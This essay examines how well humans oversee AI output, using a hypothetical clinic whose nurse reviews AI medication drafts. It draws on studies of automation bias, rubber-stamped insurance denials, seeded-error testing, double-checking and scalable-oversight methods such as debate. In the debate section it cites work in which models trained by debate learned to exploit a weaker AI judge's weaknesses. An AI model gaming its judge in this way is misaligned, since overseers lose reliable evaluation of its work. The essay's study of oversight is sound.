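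Google's researchers designed the AI, the editing screen and the test, and they had an interest in the AI doing well. The setting was also artificial, since actors typed their symptoms, the human interviewers had no training in the unusual format, and reviewers could not ask the patient further questions. In a real clinic, calling the patient might be the most useful part of the review. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often editing would do harm in practice, but they give little reason to assume that an experienced physician's edits will improve a good AI's diagnosis.

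In the 2026 revision of *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians the kind of questions that primary care doctors send to specialists, and asked for a management plan. These physicians clearly lacked some of the knowledge they needed. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they still scored below several leading models working alone. Those who used the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average and left out many of its sound recommendations.

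If the physicians had included all of the AI's recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the AI's own. They added things the AI had missed, but lost more by ignoring its advice. However, the scoring favoured completeness, so a physician who left out a minor follow-up step lost points for what may have been a reasonable choice.

### What a reviewer never sees

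More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI recommendations were omissions, such as failing to order a crucial test. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch because the draft contains nothing wrong. To notice that a kidney test is missing, the clinic's nurse has to know that it belongs there, and a less-expert reviewer may lack that kind of knowledge.

People can also become less watchful when an AI flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten NHS breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The drop was large, although the study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test.

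In the clinic, some of the AI's omissions never reach the nurse. If a patient should stop taking a drug but the AI drafts no change, even a skilled and careful nurse has nothing to review. Measuring *c* on the 400 drafts would leave out these omissions and so overstate how many of the AI's errors the nurse can correct.

### Evidence beside the answer

A less-expert reviewer might do better if the AI supplied some of the missing knowledge, most simply by showing its sources. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to rate whether each of CORA's citations supported its answer. When the physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they saw a supporting citation and 34% if they did not.

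The same sources made CORA's errors more convincing. When the physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if one did. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random, so a question that made the wrong answer tempting might also have made its citation look relevant.

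Trusting the citations was reasonable, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought the citations supported its answer, compared with 65.8% of the others. But a source can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. A physician who treats a relevant source as proof will accept the AI's most convincing mistakes.

A useful aid gives the reviewer something to check that requires less expertise than making the original decision. The g-AMIE transcript gave reviewers a way to check for invented details, much as an order gives a technician a way to check a packet. AI has improved cancer detection in screening trials but did not help physicians in a trial of open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this is because a reader can quickly inspect a spot that the AI has marked, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making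 one. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. If it is right, showing the nurse the hospital's medication list, which includes bisoprolol, would help more with the clinic's diltiazem order than showing an article on blood pressure.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers in scalable oversight test aids for non-expert reviewers in sandwiching experiments, where non-experts work with a model and experts only grade the results. In an early proof of concept from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that non-experts who talked to an unreliable language model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people working without it.

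Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed those data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who continued the conversation beyond one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. This strategy doesn't require them to spot the model's mistakes, and it helps less as models learn the facts that people used to supply.

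Their own experiments used questions that most participants could not answer unaided. In the first, 192 people consulted a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second, people researched the model's answers online, and one group also had the model's guidance on checking them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

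Later work keeps the sandwiching design but changes the task. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight (2026)* has a user with little software expertise guide a model as it writes the requirements for a product. An expert who was not involved then evaluates the document. The measure of success is how close the non-expert comes to what an expert supervisor would have achieved.

Another approach is to have an AI critique the output. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a model to point out flaws in summaries, and people who used it found more flaws. But *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback (2023)* notes that such a critic corrects judgments in only one direction, because it points out faults but never strengths. In the clinic, a critic would probably raise *c*, but it could also raise *h*. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a critic that comments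 on every draft will look for faults in 380 correct ones.

Debate is meant to remove that imbalance. Two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped it would reward the truth, since each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) includes a history of the early experiments, which gave mixed results. Short debates did not help judges in 2022. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. In 2024, debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges under that condition, but without the hidden text, judges did not consistently do better than they did alone.

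Comparisons with a single adviser can make debate look better than it is, since in most of these experiments the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Still, Recchia and colleagues note a danger in the 2024 work by Khan and colleagues, where judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. A nurse who reads only the AI's justification for a draft also sees one side, although the clinic's AI is not meant to argue for wrong answers.

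The results from 2025 and 2026 are more favourable to debate with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims (2025)*, people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged disputed factual claims with 70.1% accuracy after a debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text, on little-known scientific and technological developments. They had about half their judges start with a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The final score is still low, since each question had two possible answers and guessing would have scored 50%.

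Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. An organisation should therefore be careful about replacing a human judge with a cheaper model based on results from human judges.

Debate is also unlikely to keep pace with AI indefinitely. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)*, which uses debate to produce training signals, cites a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues (2025). Debate worked best of the four for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which models that trained by debating before a weaker AI judge learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

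Debate would be too slow for most of the clinic's drafts. In Carro's experiment, each of the two debaters had three turns of up to 100 words. Reading 600 words at 240 words a minute takes two and a half minutes, about twice the nurse's allowance for an entire draft. Judges who started out less confident gained more from debate, so it might help the clinic most on drafts where the nurse is unsure or is about to overrule the AI. A short argument for each side at that point could prevent some harmful overrides, but it would not catch errors that the nurse confidently approves.

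## When does review become rubber-stamping?

The clinic's nurse might approve the dangerous diltiazem order because they don't know the drugs interact, or because they don't check. Only the failure to check is rubber-stamping, but the clinic's records show the same approval either way.

### Four errors in eighteen messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested physicians on a task they knew well. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth, written to a child's family, attributed signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

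In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. The average physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician caught all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that five physicians caught the ketoacidosis error and that 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

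At least 13 physicians missed each error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited each faulty message without correcting the error. An organisation that treated edits as proof of careful review would have been wrong about those physicians.

Lack of knowledge probably explains few of these misses. Some physicians may have been behind on vaccine guidance, but primary care physicians learn the signs of ketoacidosis and blood clots in training. However, no comparison group wrote replies without the AI, so it is unclear how many physicians would have missed the same signs anyway. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

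### Why people stop checking

People monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant over time if an AI seldom makes errors. Biro and colleagues suggest this happened to the physicians in their study, although a session of 18 messages leaves little time to lose vigilance.

The clinic's nurse would have much longer, at 72 seconds per draft. At that pace, the nurse comes across an error every six minutes on average if the AI is right 80% of the time, but only every two hours if it is right 99% of the time. Nobody tells the nurse about the errors that got through, so skimming seems to work.

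A finished draft can also influence a reviewer who does look carefully. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this effect, known as anchoring, in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

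In a statistical model of the experts' final answers, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44 without the countdown, compared with 0.50 and 0.48 with it. Relying on the AI was often sensible, since the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues then looked for automation bias, using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. They counted readings in which the expert's original estimate was on the correct side of the cut-off, but the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 readings (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it appeared to make it worse. The average error in these readings was 19.4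 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it.

The difference in severity is weak evidence, because it comes from two groups of only 19 readings each, with widely varying errors, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it statistically. Some of the 38 reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency, since the experts never repeated the task without the AI. A ten-second countdown is unlike a real backlog, as they acknowledge. If the result holds, though, a clinic that only counted the errors its hurried nurse approved could miss that those errors were getting more serious.

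Disagreeing with the AI also takes longer than agreeing. The nurse can approve a draft with a click, but has to justify a correction or explain a referral to the physician. If each correction or referral takes five minutes, 40 of them use three hours and 20 minutes of an eight-hour day and leave 47 seconds for each of the other 360 drafts. Each objection therefore leaves less time to find other errors. A daily target for drafts cleared would add to the pressure, much as the cytology slide count does.

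### 1.2 seconds per claim

The health insurer Cigna is an extreme example of review organised for speed. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took only 10 seconds to sign 50.

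Cigna's PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) software, adopted more than a decade earlier, was much simpler than a language model. It compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular conditions, and marked the claim for denial if the procedure didn't match the diagnosis. The case therefore shows how people can approve software output in bulk, but not how they respond to a fluent AI that explains its reasons.

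Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims without checking them because a full review could cost a few hundred dollars, often more than the claim itself. PxDx let the company deny these claims without a full review. Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which would leave most mistaken denials uncorrected. One patient, himself a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

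Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not prevent anyone from receiving care. Fast denials can still be correct, and ProPublica did not establish how many of the 300,000 were wrong. But a doctor cannot examine a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so any correct denials were correct because of the list.

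Patients sued Cigna in California. Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* covers the 2025 ruling that let the case continue, although the court dismissed all the claims of three patients and part of the other patients' claims. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to decide whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed to finish arguing in March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

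California has also changed its law with Senate Bill 1120, which since January 2025 has forbidden insurers to let software deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's own history. But Cigna's denials already carried a doctor's signature, so regulators would need evidence of how clinicians reached their decisions to check whether insurers comply.

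### Approving an AI agent's commands

Programmers face a similar task when they use AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. The agent may ask permission before it runs a command, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. People may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want something different.

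Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Approving the command did nothing, because only the text on the screen had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they blocked about 5%.

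People don't forget what a dangerous command looks like within an hour or two, so this drop looks like the result of testers trying less hard. But part of it may arise because testers who click quickly get through more requests, so careless testers may be overrepresented among those who reached 50. The testers also had no work of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than people protecting their own files.

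Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company therefore had an interest in human review looking poor. OpenAI has made a similar change to its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) says that users approve commands they do not fully understand because of "lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both". Someone reading a log of approvals can't tell which of these causes applied.

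Some users stop approving individual commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. They may be supervising the work as a whole instead of each step. That isn't necessarily rubber-stamping, but whether it is safer depends on whether they interrupt in time.

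### Ignoring the AI instead

People do not always accept what an AI gives them. Mandal and colleagues, in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), examined the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system. Over ten months, an AI drafted replies to their patients' messages, and they used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the team improved the AI's instructions. The AI drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

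Clinicians' use of AI drafts varies between hospitals. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, found that clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies. An early pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, found average use of 20% after five weeks, close to the New York figure.

The New York clinicians' low use of the drafts does not show that they were checking carefully. A clinician who ignored a draft may have read it and found it poor, or may not have read it at all. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* suggests that the drafts fitted poorly into the clinicians' work, and that constantly reading AI text takes effort. The drafts also saved little time. The median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without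 one.

These clinicians and Anthropic's testers may have behaved differently because different options were easier for them. The clinicians could ignore the draft and reply as usual, but the testers had to click before they could continue, and approving was quickest. The clinic's nurse is in the testers' position. If the clinic instead required the nurse to write each medication change, with the AI's draft available in a side panel, the nurse might ignore good drafts.

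### What 98% approval shows

A high approval rate can mean either that reviewers are careless or that the AI's output is good. Suppose 392 of the clinic's 400 drafts are sound. A nurse who reads every draft and rejects the eight faulty ones approves 98%, the same rate as a nurse who reads none and rejects eight at random. The second nurse would stop a faulty draft only about once every six days. The physicians who released 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages may have been right to do so.

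A reviewer can approve almost every request and still catch most problems. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that reached it, but refused 90.3% of test cases in which an agent did something harmful that the user had not asked for.

The approval rate becomes useful once the clinic has an independent estimate of the AI's error rate. If 20 of the 400 drafts are faulty and the nurse approves 98%, the nurse has rejected only eight drafts. At least 12 faulty drafts therefore got through, however carefully the nurse read them.

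### Planting errors on purpose

The most direct way to measure whether reviewers are checking is to seed the review stream with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The experiments by Biro and Anthropic both used this method. In a working clinic, if the nurse approved a seeded order, the software would also have to cancel it before it reached the pharmacy.

Suppose the clinic plants 50 errors among 8,000 real drafts over 20 working days, and the nurse catches 20 of the errors. The estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.6% to 53.8% by the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion.

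The clinic can use this to estimate how many real errors the nurse missed. Suppose the nurse also found 60 real errors that month, and the physician confirmed them. If the nurse catches a share *s* of all errors, the number missed is about:

60 × (1 − *s*)/*s*

| Nurse's catch rate (*s*) | Real errors that month | Real errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 217 | 157 |
| 40% | 150 | 90 |
| 53.8% | 112 | 52 |

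The best estimate is that 90 faulty orders reached patients, but about 50 to 160 is plausible. Even that range is too narrow, because it ignores chance variation in the count of 60. The clinic would need about 200 seeded errors to halve the width of the catch rate's interval. Anthropic's estimate is far more precise, at 11.6% to 15.8% by the same method, because more than a thousand people each faced one dangerous command.

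The calculation also assumes that seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If the clinic plants obvious overdoses while the AI's real errors are missing kidney tests, the nurse's measured catch rate will be too high. If the nurse caught 20% of real errors, they would have missed 240. The clinic should therefore copy its seeded errors from mistakes the AI has made, including omissions.

Seeded errors can also help separate a lack of effort from a lack of knowledge. The clinic could give the nurse a similar set of drafts in a quiet room, with no time limit and a warning that some are wrong. If the nurse catches 70% of the errors there but only 40% in normal work, the nurse knows enough to catch many of the errors they miss during the day. A lighter workload or a different routine would then help more than a pharmacology course. If the nurse catches 40% in both settings, the clinic needs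 to improve the nurse's knowledge or the information on the screen.

Reading time is easier to measure but shows less. At 240 words a minute, an 80-word draft takes 20 seconds to read, so a nurse who approves it in three seconds cannot have read it. A long reading time proves little, because the nurse may have been answering the phone. Even if the nurse was reading, the time doesn't show what they were checking. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, access to AI drafts was associated with longer reading times but no change in the time spent replying. The physicians may have spent the extra time checking carefully or just reading more text.

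In blind re-review, a second qualified person checks a sample of the drafts without knowing what the nurse decided. This finds real errors, including types that nobody thought to plant. But the sample must be large. If 90 errors are hidden among about 7,900 approved drafts, a random sample of 100 has nearly a one-in-three chance of containing none of them. The second reviewer will also miss some errors.

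### Getting people to look

There is little evidence that having reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's protects them from anchoring. Rosbach's experts had already judged every image alone, but two weeks later they still moved towards the AI's estimate, even when it was poor. The physicians who used CORA also answered first, yet some gave up correct answers for its wrong ones. Neither study compared these reviewers with a group that saw the AI's answer first, so judging first may have given them some protection.

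Having the nurse work out each medication change before seeing the AI's proposal would also take up much of the time the AI is supposed to save. The clinic could do this for a small random sample, perhaps 20 drafts a day. This would also show how often the nurse's view changes after seeing the draft, and in which direction.

Another option is to ask people for fewer approvals. Anthropic's automated check handles routine commands, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. If reliable software could clear 320 of the clinic's 400 drafts, the nurse would have six minutes for each of the remaining 80. If the software held back the faulty drafts, the nurse would also see more errors per hour, which might help the nurse stay vigilant. But any faulty draft the software cleared would reach the pharmacy without the nurse seeing it.

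Human review can work well when errors are common and easy to spot. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors that common give reviewers a reason to keep looking, and reviewers can often spot a garbled sentence without medical reasoning. They lose both advantages with a better AI, because its few remaining errors are in fluent text that looks like everything else they have approved that day.

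## Does adding another reviewer make the chain safer?

A second reviewer may catch errors that the first one misses. Suppose the clinic's AI produces 20 faulty drafts a day and the nurse catches 40% of them. If the clinic then asks the physician to re-read every draft the nurse approved, how much this helps depends on whether the physician misses the same errors as the nurse.

### Errors the nurse has already missed

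If the nurse catches a share *c* of the errors, and the physician catches a share *m* of the ones the nurse missed, together they catch:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*

If the physician also catches 40% of errors, independently of the nurse, then *m* is 40% and together they catch 64%. If the physician catches only 10% of what the nurse missed, the total is 46%.

| Physician's catch rate on the nurse's misses (*m*) | Caught by either | Extra faulty drafts caught per day | Still missed |
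|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0 | 12 |
| 10% | 46% | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| 40% | 64% | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 70% | 82% | 8.4 | 3.6 |

The clinic cannot tell which row it is in from the physician's overall catch rate. A physician who catches 85% of the errors the nurse also catches, but only 10% of the others, catches 40% of all errors. On a test of ordinary errors, this physician would score the same as one who raises the total to 64%.

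The clinic can measure *m* by having both people review the same seeded errors separately. Only the errors the nurse misses count toward the estimate, so the test needs many seeded errors. If the nurse misses 30 of 50 seeded errors and the physician catches three of those 30, the estimate for *m* is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 26%.

The physician's chance of catching an error the nurse missed depends largely on why the nurse missed it. The physician may well spot a drug interaction the nurse did not know about, and almost any fresh reader might catch an error the nurse missed because of tiredness. But if the clinic's record omits the bisoprolol, the physician reading the same record will miss the interaction too.

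A second reviewer can also introduce errors into correct drafts. If the physician wrongly changes 1% of the roughly 370 correct drafts, that adds 3.7 errors a day, which is more than the 1.2 the physician fixes when *m* is 10% but fewer than the 4.8 fixed when *m* is 40%.

### Pairs searching for a letter

Social loafing is the psychological term for putting less effort into a task when sharing it with others. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether social loafing undermines double inspection. Participants searched for the letter E in grainy images that imitated mammograms, with Fs as decoys. They had to move a small window over each image to sharpen it, so the software could record where they looked and for how long. Only one image in ten contained an E.

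In the blinded experiment, 60 people worked alone or in pairs whose members could not see each other's marks. People working alone found an average of 3.58 of every nine targets, or 40%. Two independent people with that catch rate would find 64%, as in the clinic example, and the pairs actually found 71%. Pair members searched for about as long as people working alone, so there was no sign of loafing. The averages imply that second inspectors found about 42% of the targets that first inspectors missed, close to the 46% they found overall, so having the same task and training did not make the two people miss the same targets.

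In the nonblinded experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors searched each image for an average of 7.0 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors.

That difference is weaker evidence of loafing than it seems, because people working alone took 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly longer than the second inspectors took. First inspectors may have tried harder because they knew someone would see their work.

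Pairs still found 6.06 of the nine unmarked targets, while people working alone found 3.21. The score for pairs is somewhat artificial because second inspectors never saw their partners' real marks and Cymek combined the two sets of finds afterwards. Pairs also raised more false alarms than individuals in both experiments, though false alarms were rare.

The participants had nothing else to do, which probably helped. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people had two other tasks to do at the same time. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's decisions checked much less than people working alone, although pairs still found more defects than individuals. The clinic's physician also has patients to see, so the physician's situation is closer to the earlier experiment.

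### Checking after a reliable machine

In the clinic, the reviewer follows an AI rather than another person. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for scratches, cracks and bad soldering on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others believed an industrial robot had already inspected the boards, and they saw its marks. The robot's marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the task, but in the last quarter it missed five of 24 defects.

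Students who inspected boards after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while those working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups searched for about as long, covered about as much of each board and said they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues infer that the first group looked without paying full attention, which measures of search time and scrolling would not detect.

The result is tentative because the published test statistic corresponds to a two-sided P-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The students also had no warning that the robot might get worse.

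Even with the loss of attention, the robot and student together did better than either alone. In the last quarter, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects and students found an average of 3.3 of the other five, for a combined 93%. The robot alone found 79%, and students alone found about 80%. With full attention, each student would have found about one more defect, raising the combined figure to about 97%.

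### Two nurses, one medicine

Hospitals have double-checked medicines for decades. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues sent observers to nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney to watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's record.

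The hospital's policy required an independent check for most doses, in which a second nurse verifies the dose without hearing the first nurse's conclusion. Nurses double-checked 93.5% of the 3,563 doses that needed an independent check, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. Almost all the others were primed checks, in which one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the name of the drug.

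These checks made no clear difference to the error rate. At least one error occurred in 40.5% of double-checked doses and in 42.4% of doses where the second check was incomplete or missing. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Both rates are high partly because the study counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error.

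Members of the research team later wrote in Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that large studies had confirmed "the absence of any safety benefit" from double-checking as nurses practise it. That claim is too strong, because their own data are compatible with a reduction of up to 35% in the odds of an error. The nurses also didn't skip checks at random. If they skipped them mainly for doses they felt sure about, the comparison would hide some of the benefit.

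Double-checking looked more useful when nurses chose to do it. The hospital left the second check optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses made one for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the checked doses than for the unchecked ones. Nurses with under two years' experience were the most likely to ask for a check, so some may have asked because they were unsure. Nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general, which would lower their error rate even if the second nurse didn't help.

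The checks may also have become routine because so many were mandatory. Each took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. At that rate, double-checking the clinic's 400 drafts would take nearly 43 hours a day. A draft should take less time than a dose, which can require measuring and calculating. But the clinic would still be tempted to save time by having the nurse tell the physician what to look for.

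Other evidence on double-checking is sparse and mixed. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or do not follow double-checking rules. Interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse made the rules harder to follow. It also notes that earlier reviews found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. One of those reviews identified three good-quality studies, of which one found a benefit, one found none, and one measured only whether nurses did the checks.

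PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* is more favourable, citing two good-quality studies that described the checks as independent and found fewer errors with them. It acknowledges that none of the studies it discusses compared error rates after independent and primed checks. The case for independence therefore depends partly on the reasonable assumption that people are more likely to repeat a mistake they have just heard.

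In a simulation trial described by Westbrook and colleagues, seven of the 21 pairs of nurses told to double-check found the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs told to single-check. The difference is large but could be due to chance (P ≈ 0.07 by Fisher's exact test), and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

A completed check may also cover very little. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid, participants carried out a median of one of the seven double-check steps. Only 48% checked the dose, which was the most common step.

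The person who checks is also not always more expert than the person whose work they check. Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues observed three children's units in the north of England for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024). Less experienced staff prescribed and verified medicines, while more experienced nurses gave them. Formal checks fitted poorly into the work, and parents often supplied essential information about their children's drugs. For some errors, calling the patient or a parent might therefore help more than having a second professional read the same chart.

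### What the attending does not hear

A junior doctor can also bring an AI into the chain. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot about a patient, forms a view and presents the case to an attending. Two humans nominally check the AI, but the attending may not know that an AI was involved.

*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical failure. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department enters into a language model the symptoms of a patient with unusual chest pain and subtle changes on a heart tracing. The model lists muscle pain or anxiety as the most likely causes and plays down rarer, more dangerous ones, so the doctor delays the blood test that would have shown a heart attack.

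An attending then joins the case. The resident reports "atypical chest pain, probably muscular", and the attending has to judge that conclusion without seeing how the resident reached it.

| What happened before the presentation | What the resident might say | What the attending cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The resident typed a description of the patient | Nothing about it | Whether the description left out the changes on the tracing |
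| The AI listed several causes in order of likelihood | Only the top one | Which dangerous causes the AI ranked lower |
| The resident changed their mind after reading the answer | Only the final diagnosis | Whether the resident originally suspected the heart |

The resident's view may sound like independent support for the diagnosis when it is largely the AI's answer in the resident's words. If the attending then gives the same AI the same summary, the AI may repeat its answer. The three apparent opinions would then come from one model and one incomplete description. The resident may also mention only the findings that fit the diagnosis, as in the reassuring handover before Jack Adcock's death.

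Yuh, Cho and Lee, in *The AI Colleague*, point out that AI-written text enters a clinical team's discussions in the same register as human speech. A fluent sentence is harder to recognise as a machine's output than an alarm or a risk score, especially once a colleague has repeated it.

Juniors need someone to check their reviews. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. They also warn of "mis-skilling", in which a junior learns the wrong lesson from an AI's errors. A mis-skilled resident could repeat the AI's mistake months later without consulting the AI, and the attending would then be even less likely to trace the mistake to its source.

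It is unclear how often attendings unknowingly review an AI's reasoning. *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine* reports a survey of 2,850 resident physicians, of whom 12.1% had received training in using generative AI as a search engine. Among the residents who used it this way, only 13% made it their main resource for working out possible diagnoses, while 54% relied mainly on textbooks. But AI use has grown quickly, and an AI can influence a decision without being the main resource.

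Abdulnour and colleagues propose that supervisors ask about AI use directly. According to the summary in *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, the attending first asks how the resident worked out the problem, then which tool they used, what they typed, how they tested the answer, and whether the AI added to their reasoning or replaced it. The attending may also ask the resident to present a case without AI. This is a proposal for teaching. It takes time that a busy attending may not have, and it depends on the resident answering honestly.

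The attending may be reluctant to ask about a resident's use of AI. Chang and Day (2025), in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, ask doctors who teach to imagine that they know little about AI, worry that it "knows" more than they do, and see a resident on his phone just before he presents a complicated case. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) acknowledges that many trainees will have more experience with AI than their teachers.

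Passing the full AI exchange to the attending would restore the missing information, but it would also prime the attending's review. The attending could avoid this by looking at the heart tracing and naming the likely causes before reading the exchange. That is practical for one patient whose condition is worrying, but probably not for a whole ward.

### An AI as the extra reviewer

A second AI could re-read all 400 of the clinic's drafts in minutes, and it would not miss more errors as the day went on. But it may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the drafts. If the clinic used the same model for both jobs, a gap in the model's training could cause both the error in a draft and the checker's failure to catch it. A model from another company might not solve this, since AI companies train their models on much of the same public text.

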